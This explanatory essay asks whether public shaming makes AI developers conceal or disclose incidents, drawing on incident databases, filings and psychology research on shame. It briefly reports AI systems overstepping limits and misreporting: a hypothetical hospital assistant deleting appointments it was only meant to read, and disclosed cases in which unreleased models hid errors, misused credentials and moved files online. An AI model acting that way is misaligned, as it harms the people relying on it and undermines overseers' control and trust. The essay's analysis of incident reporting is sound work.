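# Does public shaming make AI developers hide incidents or report them?

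## What is the claim that shaming leads to hiding?

Naming and shaming means publicly identifying a person or organisation as having done wrong, to change its behaviour or that of others. Newspapers shame polluters, tax authorities shame tax evaders, and human rights groups shame governments. AI developers are now regular targets too. Reporters, campaigners and officials criticise them by name when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, or when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) breaks into a system without permission.

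One worry about this practice is that it backfires, and the worry leans on psychology. Shame is a painful judgement on oneself as a whole, or on how one looks to others, after a failure. A common reading of the research is that ashamed people hide. It takes four links to get from there to a prediction about AI:

1. Public exposure causes shame.
2. Shame causes hiding.
3. Companies behave in this respect as people do.
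4. So AI developers who are shamed will report fewer incidents.

Each step from shaming to hiding can fail even if the others hold. Exposure may leave people angry at the critic or indifferent, rather than ashamed. Someone who does feel ashamed may apologise and repair the damage. Within a company, staff may feel ashamed while the executives, lawyers and press officers who help decide whether to publish an account of the failure feel little about it. And a developer that wants to hide a failure may be unable to, because a customer saw it or because one of the new reporting laws requires the developer to disclose it.

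Companies may also hide incidents for reasons that have nothing to do with shame. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, comes closer than most to claiming that shaming leads to hiding in AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that aviation's reporting systems work because people know that reports are meant to prevent a repeat, not to punish, and that AI needs the same "blameless" culture. But he attributes companies' silence to the risk of lawsuits. People suing for damages must show a harm, and their lawyers can demand to see a company's own written record of harms. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome. A company that reasons this way will stay quiet even if nobody there feels ashamed and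 the press isn't hostile.

### Incidents, near-misses and who sees them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits its developer set. It would be an incident if a hospital's AI assistant, built to read the appointment book but never change it, deleted eleven appointments one night. A near-miss is an event that does no harm but could foreseeably have become an incident. It would be a near-miss if a faulty update gave the same assistant the ability to delete appointments over a weekend, but it had deleted none when an engineer noticed on Monday.

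Other sources define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near-misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses "incident" only for actual harm, and its *Name it to tame it* calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database accepts near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the damage, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. By default, the database also excludes model errors that stay inside testing. So an agent that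 ignores its limits in a closed test and hurts nobody is an incident on the definition above, at most a hazard for the OECD, and usually not listed in the AI Incident Database, the best-known public record.

That gap matters because much of the trouble happens in closed tests. The hospital's patients would turn up for appointments that no longer existed, and one of them might call a journalist, but a test inside a company has no such witnesses. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 OpenAI added six cases to those already public from that summer's agent incidents. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, all six happened during training and evaluation and involved unreleased models, which had, among other things, hidden errors, misused credentials and moved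 files online. If OpenAI had kept quiet, outsiders would have had little chance of finding out.

Developers also use their strongest models in-house to automate their own research. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, describe outside oversight of that work as limited. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, relayed a warning from the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies often run such models without safeguards. Ajeya Cotra, of the independent evaluator METR, writes of a "massive information asymmetry" between the companies and outside scientists. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that what the companies do say about safety is mostly too general for anyone to confirm or refute.

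Under US law, a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to publish it unless the event also exposes private data, matters to investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule for a particular industry (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

The public record of AI incidents comes mainly from the press. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, mainly news articles. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read about AI failures. The OECD's monitor also draws on news articles, and a channel for open submissions was still in development according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Mengesha and colleagues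 describe a funnel that an incident must pass through to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it; the record must reach a person who will report it; the database must pick up the report; and the event must fit the database's scope. A developer that successfully hides an incident stops it early in the funnel, so it never appears in the database. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that harms inside private organisations may be under-represented and that a lack of records is not evidence of a lack of incidents.

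### What a developer can do after a failure

After the deletions, the developer of the hospital assistant can tell the public what happened, which is disclosure. It can tell an authority or a closed group, such as other developers, which is reporting, and the public may never learn of it. California's law and the EU's AI Act both use this kind of reporting for the most serious cases. Concealment is knowing of the event and either saying nothing or describing it in a way that hides its nature. The developer can also publish something vague, such as a line in the next product document saying that assistants may occasionally take unintended actions. It may also not know that anything happened because it kept no logs. This is a case of not looking, which means avoiding the tests, logs or reviews that would reveal incidents, so that there is nothing to disclose.

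Vague wording is common, at least in the filings that listed companies must make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies' filings from before and after each one. The companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. In 845 cases, the company listed that general type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 378 of these, and in another 368 it changed the wording without adding anything about that type of risk. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that such an incident had already happened.

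These figures are weaker evidence of concealment than they look. The filings exist to inform investors, so Alphabet has no legal duty to report a failure that costs it a negligible part of its revenue. The sample also leaves out private companies, which is a serious omission because the incident databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

A developer that doesn't look for incidents is harder to catch than one that finds them and stays silent, because there is no document to leak and no employee with a secret. Outsiders can't tell it from a developer with nothing to find. For this reason, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, in an early overview of incident reporting for AI, urged developers not only to report the incidents they knew of but also to try to notice others, by testing models for unwanted behaviour and monitoring how people use them. McGregor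 observes that many companies do something in between, collecting what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws. These serve some of the purposes of an incident log without using the words "harm" or "incident".

### Conduct and candour

Conduct is how safely a firm behaves, and candour is how fully it tells others about its failures. A firm can improve one without improving the other, though they are easy to confuse because a company that does well on one gets credit for both. For example, McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase the company's liabilities. A firm that followed this advice would become safer, but the public might hear no more from it than before.

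Counting reports does not separate the two. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities: how willing people are to report, how widely people use the systems, and how often the systems do harm per use. For one developer's published incidents this comes to a simple product:

published incidents = number of tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents published

Here is an invented developer whose published count doubles in a year, with two different stories behind the doubling.

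| | Tasks | Incidents per million tasks | Share published | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 2 | half | 10 |
| Year 2, first story | 20 million | 1 | all | 20 |
| Year 2, second story | 10 million | 8 | a quarter | 20 |

In the first story, the developer has halved its failure rate and now publishes every failure. In the second, its systems fail four times as often and it publishes a smaller share of the failures. Someone who saw only the last column could not tell the two stories apart, and might well criticise the first developer for its record.

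Sometimes the other quantities are known. US regulators require companies with self-driving cars to report certain crashes, so the companies have little choice about disclosing them. In those reports, Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, about 1.9 times as many. But the cars were also driving far more. Waymo, the largest operator, announced its 100 millionth driverless mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026. With a fixed duty to report and an estimate of miles, an analyst can begin to judge whether the cars are getting safer. For most other AI harms, figures on use do not exist or are not public.

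Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing one period with another, because a steady bias in reporting distorts a trend less than a total. This is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't help here. It works only if developers report a roughly constant share of incidents, and the dispute is about whether that share drops after public criticism.

### The critics, and the case for publicity

AI developers face pressure from journalists who report on them, campaign groups that organise around those stories, rating bodies that grade their safety practices, and researchers at rival companies and universities who publish the flaws they find. Officials can also investigate and fine them, and litigants can win damages and obtain their emails. Only some of this is shaming in the everyday sense. A developer that falls silent after a lawsuit may be responding to the damages rather than the embarrassment.

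The claim that firms have little reason to disclose anything without publicity is at least as plausible as the worry that shaming leads to hiding. Brundage and colleagues made the underlying argument in 2020, in a passage that Stein-Perlman and colleagues reprint. Left alone, an organisation that develops AI has an incentive to report mainly good news. A firm that shares an incident bears the harm, such as bad press, while everyone who learns from the incident benefits. On this view, companies are silent before anyone criticises them, so it makes little sense to blame critics for the silence.

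The same argument can also support the other side, though, since Brundage and colleagues want to reduce bad press by letting firms share incidents anonymously. The effect of publicity depends largely on what the critics punish. A week of hostile headlines about a developer's frank account of an incident discourages disclosure, but publicity discourages hiding if reporters catch a developer concealing the same incident and the headlines are about the concealment.

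There is some evidence that outside pressure changes how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues list companies that acted after an incident: Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. They write that these changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. None of the cases involved a company volunteering a failure that nobody knew about.

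There is less evidence on candour. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, reviewed all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, nearly all of which were there because someone had already written about them publicly. Only 48 included a response from a developer, a deployer or another party involved. Many incidents in which a large technology company both built and ran the system drew few formal responses or none. Editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so the total understates how often companies answered, but the share is only 5.8% among incidents added since then. Press coverage mostly did not get these companies to respond, at least not in a form that reached the database.

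## Do people who feel shame hide what they did?

Suppose an engineer learns that her update made the hospital assistant delete those eleven appointments. Most psychologists would call her reaction shame if she thinks "I'm no good at this job", and guilt if she thinks "I should have tested that update". The distinction comes from the psychoanalyst Helen Block Lewis, who wrote that shame is "directly about the self", whereas guilt is about what a person did or didn't do. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective on Guilt* (Dempsey, 2017) traces some forty years of research back to it.

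The American psychologist June Tangney and her colleagues used this distinction to predict that people who condemn themselves as a whole would want to disappear and would deny the failure or blame someone else, while people who condemn a single act would apologise, confess and repair the damage. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame*, a critique of this research, summarises Tangney and Ronda Dearing's reasoning that a self seems much harder to change than a behaviour. The engineer can test her next update properly, but she can't easily become a different person. If she believes the fault lies in who she is, she will expect facing the hospital to hurt without fixing anything.

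By that reasoning, people hide because the failure looks unfixable. It gives no reason to expect that someone who is ashamed but thinks she can fix the problem will hide what she did.

### Shame and reoffending

In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) tested the prediction with 476 jail inmates. Soon after the inmates arrived, the researchers measured how prone they were to shame, guilt and blaming other people. They interviewed 332 of the inmates a year after release and checked the official arrest records of 446. Inmates who were prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in that first year. Proneness to shame did not by itself predict reoffending.

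Shame-proneness did not predict reoffending overall because two effects offset each other. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame others, and those who blamed others reoffended more. But when the researchers controlled for blame, shame-prone inmates reoffended less. Tangney and colleagues found that this pattern came mainly from the questionnaire items about wanting to hide. According to a passage of the study reprinted in Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?*, condemning oneself as a whole did not account for it. This is a problem for the theory, which holds that self-condemnation makes shame harmful. It also means that the wish to hide was linked to more reoffending through blaming others, but to less once blame was controlled for.

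Part of the apparent benefit of hiding may come from how the researchers measured reoffending. They knew of new offences only from arrest records and from what the former inmates told them. Someone who is good at keeping out of sight may be arrested less often and admit less to an interviewer, and so look reformed. The study also concerns a lasting tendency to feel shame, not how a person responds to one public humiliation. The researchers measured the inmates' conduct but not whether they owned up to anything.

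Other research on crime is more favourable to shame. *The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (2016) combined 25 studies and found that people who reported more guilt committed fewer offences (a correlation of −.278), as did people who reported more shame (−.130). Both links are modest. Squaring the correlations shows that guilt accounts statistically for about 8% of the variation in offending, and shame for under 2%. Still, if shame mostly made people behave worse, its correlation with offending should have been positive.

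### How psychologists measure shame

Much of the evidence against shame comes from one questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA). It asks people to imagine mishaps and rate how likely they would be to have various reactions. In one scenario, you break something at work and hide it. You score for guilt if you would think you need to fix it or get someone else to.

None of the TOSCA's shame items describes a constructive response. According to a count Dempsey cites, nine express low self-esteem, four a desire to hide or escape, one a negative emotion and one a negative judgement of oneself. The guilt items are mostly about making amends, although Dempsey was surprised that none is about wanting to confess. So a person whose shame drives her to own up can't show it on the test. When researchers find that people with high TOSCA shame scores tend to withdraw, the result partly reflects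 which items the test's designers chose.

*Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 2018) reports a similar problem with the guilt scale. People who score high on it tend to make amends but report feeling little more guilt than anyone else. The scale may be identifying people who are responsible rather than people who feel guilty.

Observing behaviour doesn't show whether ashamed people hide if researchers use hiding to identify shame. In *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, Nikolić and Hepach (2026) describe a well-known experiment in which a researcher hands a small child a treasured teddy bear, rigged so that its arm falls off during play. Some two- to four-year-olds try to mend the bear and accept responsibility, while others look away and avoid the researcher. Psychologists count the mending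 as a sign of guilt and the avoidance as a sign of shame, so they are assuming that ashamed children avoid people and can't use the experiment to test it.

### Shame as a defence of reputation

Daniel Sznycer, John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and other evolutionary psychologists propose the information threat theory, which holds that shame evolved to protect people from the spread of damaging information about them. Landers and Sznycer (2022), in *The evolution of shame and its display*, argue that our ancestors relied on their neighbours for food and care when they were hurt or ill, so a drop in their neighbours' regard could be fatal. They reason that shame should therefore deter people from acts that would harm their reputation more than they would benefit them, limit the spread of discrediting information, keep any loss of regard small, and soften its consequences.

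Hiding is therefore part of this design, but it is one tactic among several, and the best one depends on the situation. In Landers and Sznycer's example, a person who hears footsteps approaching may or may not have time to slip out of the room before being caught. Someone already caught does better to apologise, appease the witnesses or make up for the failing in some other way. Shame can also make people shift the blame or threaten others.

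If the theory is right, people should feel shame when others think badly of them, even if they have done nothing wrong. Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *The true trigger of shame* (2018). In one, American adults imagined being a waiter who shares a tip box with four colleagues and honestly swaps a $50 bill for $50 in change from the box. Some participants read that nobody else was there. Others read that two colleagues walked in while the waiter's hand was in the box, and were either distracted by looking for a lost phone or staring straight at the money. Participants expected to feel more shame when distracted colleagues were there than when nobody was, and more still when the colleagues stared, though that last difference was small enough to be chance. They also expected a stronger urge to avoid their colleagues' eyes and to leave.

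In the other experiment, 57 female students met in small groups and then played a game on computers. Each could keep the tokens she had earned or put them into a common pot, which the experimenters enlarged and divided equally. The experimenters then told each student, falsely, that everyone else had put in all their tokens. Next, the students chose whom they wanted to keep working with. Regardless of these choices, the experimenters told about half of the students that nobody wanted to work with them, with comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help", and told the rest that everyone did. The students who believed that the group had rejected them felt more ashamed. The amount they had contributed made no difference. Among the 25 who had given every token, the rejected students also reported more shame, by about the same margin, but that group is too small to settle much.

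Miceli and Castelfranchi would not call this feeling shame. In their view, people feel shame only if they share others' bad opinion of them. Someone who knows that an accusation is false feels something else, such as resentment, embarrassment or fear of the consequences. Robertson and colleagues measured shame in the game with one statement, "I feel ashamed", so they can't fully rule out that some students meant they were embarrassed. Their view implies that public shaming can make a blameless person feel shame. But if Miceli and Castelfranchi are right, a person who thinks her critics are mistaken will mostly feel wronged, and research on shame won't predict what she does next.

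### Before anyone knows

People also feel shame in advance. In *The Shame System Operates With High Precision*, Leroux, Hétu and Sznycer (2023) asked some participants in the United States and India how ashamed they would be to do various things, such as yelling in a library, and asked others how badly they would think of somebody who did them. The more harshly one group judged an act, the more shame the other expected to feel. Leroux and colleagues point out that expecting shame can stop people from doing what others despise, or lead them to do it anyway and hide it.

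Sznycer's group has also studied confession, and here they treat silence as the starting point. Sznycer, Schniter and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory adaptations for delivering information*, ask when a person who has harmed someone, and whom the victim doesn't yet suspect, should own up. Confessing brings benefits, B. The offender no longer has to live a lie, gets some credit for honesty, and may help the victim limit the damage. It also has a cost, C, which is the victim's anger and whatever follows from it. An offender who keeps quiet runs a risk, p, that the victim finds out anyway. In that case the offender pays the full cost but receives only a fraction, k, of the benefits, because the credit for honesty is gone. If the victim never finds out, nothing changes. Confession is the better choice when

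B − C > p(kB − C)

With a benefit of 2, a cost of 10 and a k of one half, confessing is better than hiding only if the chance of discovery is above 89%. If the victim would react more mildly, so that the cost is 4, the chance only has to be above 67%. If discovery is certain, confessing is always better, provided that honesty earns any credit.

The model also implies that offenders will confess more readily if they did little harm or gained a lot from the offence. A friend who took your money to pay the rent has shown you less contempt than one who took it on a whim, so you will probably be less angry.

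Sznycer and colleagues also asked 89 students to describe a real occasion when they had harmed someone who, at first, didn't know about it or didn't know who was responsible. Some described an offence they had later confessed to the victim, and others one they had not. Across these accounts and the follow-up experiments, people were readier to confess when the secret was likely to leak, when the victim had lost little and when they themselves had gained much. This pattern would mean that people confess most readily to the offences their victims least need to hear about. The real offences gave weaker support on one point, since those the students had confessed were not significantly less harmful than those they hadn't.

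However, the scales that Sznycer and colleagues used on the real offences measured the harm, the gain, the risk of a leak and the benefits of confessing, but not shame. The results fit the idea that shame makes people more likely to keep quiet, but they would look much the same if people kept quiet out of prudence alone.

Slepian, Kirby and Kalokerinos (2020), in *Shame, Guilt, and Secrets on the Mind*, measured both shame and hiding. Across four studies they questioned 1,000 people who were keeping more than 6,000 secrets, from affairs and debts to cheating at work. In two of the studies, participants rated how much shame and guilt each secret caused them. They also said how often in the past month they had held it back in conversation, and how often they had thought about it at other times. For each extra point of shame on a seven-point scale, people thought about the secret 0.6 more times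 a month in one study and 2.2 more times in the other. Shame had no detectable effect on how often they held the secret back. Guilt went with more concealment in one of the two studies, which is the opposite of what Tangney's theory would suggest. Liu, Kalokerinos and Slepian (2023) later summarised the work as finding no link between either emotion and concealment, which leaves out the guilt result.

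The study by Slepian and colleagues is some of the most direct evidence available, and it doesn't support the claim that ashamed people hide more. But everything in the sample was already a secret, so the study left out failures that participants had felt ashamed of and then told someone about. It measured how often people had to guard a secret, which depends a good deal on how often the subject comes up. If shame makes people keep a failure secret in the first place, this design would miss that effect.

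### After the failure is public

Once other people know what someone did, that person can no longer hide it but can still avoid the people who know. Psychologists long expected ashamed people to do this. Ilona de Hooge and her colleagues in the Netherlands tested the idea by having students write about a time they had felt very ashamed, a time they had felt very guilty, or an ordinary weekday. The students then chose between a task to do alone and one to do with somebody else. Of those who wrote about shame, 62% chose company, compared with 42% of those who wrote about a weekday and 25% of those who wrote about guilt.

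Writing about shame produces it only weakly, and the two tasks differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They gave students a false intelligence score, labelled "insufficient", and showed it to the rest of the group. The students who had failed in public again leaned towards working with someone, whether or not the partner knew their score. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, which Robertson and colleagues cite, found that ashamed people were especially generous to those who had witnessed their failure.

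So ashamed people often move towards others, including those who know what they did. Earlier experiments by de Hooge and her colleagues help explain why they sometimes don't. In Miceli and Castelfranchi's account of these experiments, shame sets off two motives, to restore one's damaged image and to protect it from further damage. While both are active, people practise, learn new skills or try the task again. When restoring the image looks too difficult, that motive fades and people withdraw to protect their image.

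Leach and Cidam (2015), in *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?*, tested this idea across the published literature. They combined 90 samples, totaling 12,364 people, and sorted them by how far people could still repair the failure. Their outcome was constructive approach, their term for efforts to help others and to improve oneself.

They report the results as g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person in a group is from the group's average. A g of 0 means no difference, and many psychologists treat 0.5 as medium-sized. If people rated their willingness to make amends from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20, a g of .47 would mean that ashamed people scored about 9 points higher on average than people who were not ashamed, and a g of −.34 would mean that they scored about 7 points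 lower.

Leach and Cidam found that shame went with more constructive behaviour when failures were more reparable (g = .47, 95% confidence interval .37 to .55) and with less when they were less reparable (g = −.34, −.53 to −.14). Shame also went with more constructive behaviour when people were more able to repair their image in the eyes of others (g = .37), although the interval is wide (.06 to .68). Leach and Cidam also compared shame with guilt in a smaller analysis of 42 samples.

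| | More reparable failure | Less reparable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shame, all 90 samples | .47 | −.34 |
| Shame, 42 samples | .44 | −.08 |
| Guilt, 42 samples | .43 | .27 |

When people could repair the failure, shame and guilt were equally linked to constructive behaviour. When they couldn't, guilt was still linked to some constructive behaviour and shame to none, which partly supports Lewis and Tangney's distinction. But in the 42 samples, the link between shame and constructive behaviour changed by about half a standard deviation depending on whether the failure could be repaired, which is more than the largest gap between shame and guilt. When the failure was irreparable, ashamed people behaved less constructively than others in the full set of samples, but about the same as others in the smaller set.

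Cibich, Woodyatt and Wenzel (2016) reach a similar view in *Moving beyond "shame is bad"*, a review of the literature. They describe shame as a gauge that warns people of a threat to their standing and normally prompts them to repair that standing. Shame does harm when people respond by avoiding the matter, which they are more likely to do if the shame seems irreparable. That depends on how they see themselves, other people and their own actions, and on what repair would require of them. Critics can influence whether the shame seems reparable by what they say and how they treat someone who tries to make amends.

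*Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects* (Semaan, 2025) appears to point the other way. Semaan asked 212 students to imagine that they had just missed their own monthly savings goal again. To bring on shame, she asked some of them to complete "If only I were (or weren't) …" with a type of person. To bring on guilt, she asked the others to complete "If only I had (or hadn't) …" with something they could have done differently. Then a friend offered them a tempting way to spend money. Semaan expected the shame group to give in, but only students who were generally prone to shame and not very prone to guilt, according to the TOSCA, did so.

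She concludes that shame is destructive, but her prompts may have varied how fixable the failure seemed as much as they varied shame. A student who blames the failure on the type of person she is has described it as something she can't fix, while one who blames a particular purchase has identified something she can change. The experiment also gave no one a chance to hide, because the goal was private, the failure was imaginary, and the choice was between spending and saving.

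### Would a shamed person hide the next failure?

Only the research on students' real offences and the study of secrets measured whether people hid facts. The waiters in the tip-box experiment reported an imagined urge to look away, the inmates' questionnaire asked about a wish to hide, and de Hooge's students chose company or gave things away. Leach and Cidam's outcome includes improving oneself, which a person can do without telling anyone. An engineer who secretly restores the eleven appointments and works late to fix the update is behaving constructively by that measure, even though the hospital still doesn't know. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that reparable shame makes people candid, and the earlier research didn't show that shame makes them secretive.

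If nobody knows about a failure, the research on confession suggests that people will mostly stay silent unless discovery is likely or they expect a mild reaction. The harsher the treatment they expect, the more certain of discovery they need to be before confessing is in their interest. Once the failure is public, a person who feels shame will most likely try to put it right if she sees a way to do so and to regain others' regard. If her critics treat her as beyond redemption, she is more likely to avoid them. Miceli and Castelfranchi also describe work finding that people who see a specific fault in themselves tend to feel shame and try to make up for it, while those who mainly fear condemnation tend to feel rejected and turn defensive. Criticism that names the faulty update is more likely to lead to repair than criticism that calls the engineer a disgrace.

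But the worry about public shaming is mostly about its later effects. An engineer whom newspapers shamed over the appointments may be tempted to say nothing the next time something goes wrong. These experiments end within minutes or hours of the shame, and the jail study, which lasted more than a year, measured crime. None of them shamed people for one failure and then watched whether they reported another that nobody had noticed. None involved crowds of strangers online or organisations in which many people share the blame. The model of confession suggests that the engineer's choice would depend on what she learned from the first episode. Silence would look better than before if she learned that the press is merciless, but worse if she learned that the press finds out anyway.

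## What does online shaming do to its targets and its audience?

The experiments on shame put people in front of a handful of witnesses. Online, thousands of strangers can criticise one person within hours. Psychologist Takuya Sawaoka describes one case in *Can online viral outrage change hearts and minds*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). In 2013, a woman with 170 Twitter followers posted a joke about AIDS and Africa. Tens of thousands of people replied, most of them angry, and she lost her job.

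### Many small punishments

Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel (2024), in *Morality in the anthropocene*, argue that the human urge to punish wrongdoers evolved in small groups. In those groups, anyone who rebuked an offender took a risk and had a stake in how the offender behaved next. Online, a stranger can join in with almost no effort or risk and then forget about it.

In *Group Size Effect and Over-Punishment in the Case of Third Party Enforcement* (2018), the economist Kenju Kamei tested what happens as the number of onlookers grows. In the experiment, 144 students in York played a game in pairs. Each player starts with 25 points and can send 10 of them to the other, who receives 30. Both gain if both send, but each does better by keeping the points, whatever the other does. Onlookers, who gain nothing from the game, can then spend points to punish either player, who loses three points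 for each one spent.

The students chose what they would do with one, two, four and ten onlookers. As the number rose, each onlooker's punishment of a player who had cheated a generous partner fell only slightly, so the total punishment grew steeply. The larger punishment worked as a deterrent, since the share of students who sent their points rose from 48% with one onlooker to 71% with ten.

But with ten onlookers, the punishment was no longer proportionate. In a follow-up with another 48 students, Kamei recorded how much the average onlooker in a group of ten took from each kind of player. The table shows what a player would have left after ten onlookers punished at that average rate, and after only one did. Kamei set negative totals to zero.

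| What the player did | Points before punishment | Left after one onlooker | Left after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, and so did the partner | 45 | 43 | 26 |
| Kept, though the partner sent | 55 | 40 | 0 |
| Kept, and so did the partner | 25 | 18 | 0 |
| Sent, though the partner kept | 15 | 13 | 0 |

On average, each onlooker took ten times as much from the cheat as from the cheat's victim. Yet after ten onlookers, both have nothing. The victim did nothing wrong but loses everything because a few onlookers also punish generous players.

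The students also punished more when they expected others to. When Kamei instead let the ten onlookers vote on a single level of punishment, as online critics cannot, none of the four groups punished generous players, and three avoided punishing cheats excessively.

Knowing that other people are angry can make people angrier. Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, described misdeeds to 102 Japanese students and told them that most earlier participants had found a given misdeed either "extremely bad" or "not terribly bad". The students felt more outrage at the misdeeds that others had supposedly condemned, and were more willing to fine the culprit. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in outrage, compared with 33% for how outrageous the misdeed was in the first place. Severity matters more, but people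 in a crowd who can see each other's anger will not respond to severity alone.

Harshly worded posts also spread further. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) reviews a study of more than 500,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, in which each extra word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more sharing. This correlation comes from political topics. If it holds for AI failures, a post calling the hospital assistant's developer a disgrace will reach more people than one explaining which update was faulty, although the second gives the developer more to act on.

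### What bystanders make of a pile-on

In 2018 Sawaoka and his Stanford colleague Benoît Monin published six experiments in which 3,377 participants saw a post based on a real scandal, followed by angry replies. One post was a photograph of a charity worker making an obscene gesture beside a sign asking for "Silence and Respect" at Arlington National Cemetery. According to de Witte (2018), participants who saw a single critical reply approved of it. Participants thought worse of the same reply when many others echoed it, even though its writer had no control over who would follow.

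The blogger Neuroskeptic reports in *Bad Mobs of Good People* that participants who saw ten critics disapproved of a critic by about 0.4 to 0.5 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw two. That difference is fairly small, but ten critics is also a very small mob. The result held when the offender was a rising comedian, and even when he belonged to a white supremacist organisation, although participants felt less sorry for him.

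Participants disapproved of the pile-on because they felt sympathy for the target. In a further experiment, the researchers first asked people to write a tweet condemning the offender. These people felt no such sympathy, and the pile-on did not bother them. Those who have joined in may therefore be slower to notice that it has gone too far.

In a second paper, published in 2020, Sawaoka and Monin tested whether pile-ons turn observers against the offender. Across seven experiments, 3,406 participants again saw an offensive post with either a few angry comments or many, but this time they judged the person who had posted it. Those who read many comments felt more outraged, which made them condemn the offender more. They also found the reaction excessive and felt sorry for the offender, which made them condemn the offender less. The two effects worked against each other, and participants who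 saw a pile-on were no more inclined to condemn or punish the offender than those who saw a few angry comments. This held for fairly mild offences and when the offender was a high-status public figure.

If so, the hundredth critic makes the experience worse for the target without lowering her standing among onlookers. Because she can see the insults but not the silent sympathy, she may think her reputation is worse than it is. But Neuroskeptic points out that in the 2018 experiments nobody defended the target, as somebody usually would, and nearly all the original posts were meant as jokes. An audience might also have less sympathy for a company whose product had hurt someone.

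A later experiment suggests that people can dislike shaming and still spread it. In *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments*, Chen, Dunn and colleagues (2025) showed each of 742 people one of four tweets. One tweet shamed a couple whose wedding had spread COVID-19. The others celebrated a wedding held with precautions, gave public health information, or said something neutral. Participants rated the shaming tweet the least socially acceptable of the four, at 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.77 for the neutral one. Angrier participants were less inclined to like the neutral tweet, but slightly more inclined to like, share and comment on the shaming one. Some of that anger was aimed at the shamer, since many participants criticised the tweet's author in their written answers. For liking, sharing and commenting, the study measured only what people said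 they would do.

The best evidence on who joins in comes from *Examining the role of moral, emotional, behavioural, and personality factors* (Muir, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 411 people, mostly Australian students, about how likely they would be to shame someone online. On average, they said they would not. Those who were more willing scored higher on psychopathic traits such as recklessness, and on moral grandstanding, which means voicing moral views to gain status. They also felt a stronger duty to correct other people's opinions, felt less restrained online and had less empathy. Together with the other traits in the survey and facts such as sex and time spent online, these traits accounted for 39% of the variation in willingness.

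About a fifth of the participants had been shamed online. The most common reason they gave was their appearance (22 people), followed by holding a different opinion (17). Much of what people call online shaming is therefore not a response to wrongdoing, so findings about it may not apply to a newspaper's report on a real failure.

### What targets do next

Researchers know much less about targets than about audiences. Muir and colleagues call existing knowledge of online shaming "largely anecdotal". They repeat another writer's remark that shamed people feel an "impulse to cover up and hide", but did not measure that impulse. Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel suggest that targets may feel resentment rather than guilt, and dwell on how disproportionate the reaction was instead of changing their behaviour. They add that someone driven out of one online community can easily join another, and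 present these as ideas that need testing. Sawaoka says in the SPSP article that his work with Monin didn't examine whether the prospect of a pile-on stops people from posting offensive things.

In the survey by Muir and colleagues, people who had been shamed online spent about as much time online as everyone else (the correlations with hours online and hours on social media were .02 and .04). This is some indirect evidence that targets don't usually withdraw, but many of the episodes were probably minor, and people who had left social media for good were less likely to be in the sample. People who had been shamed were also more likely to have shamed somebody else (a correlation of .27), though the survey doesn't show which came first.

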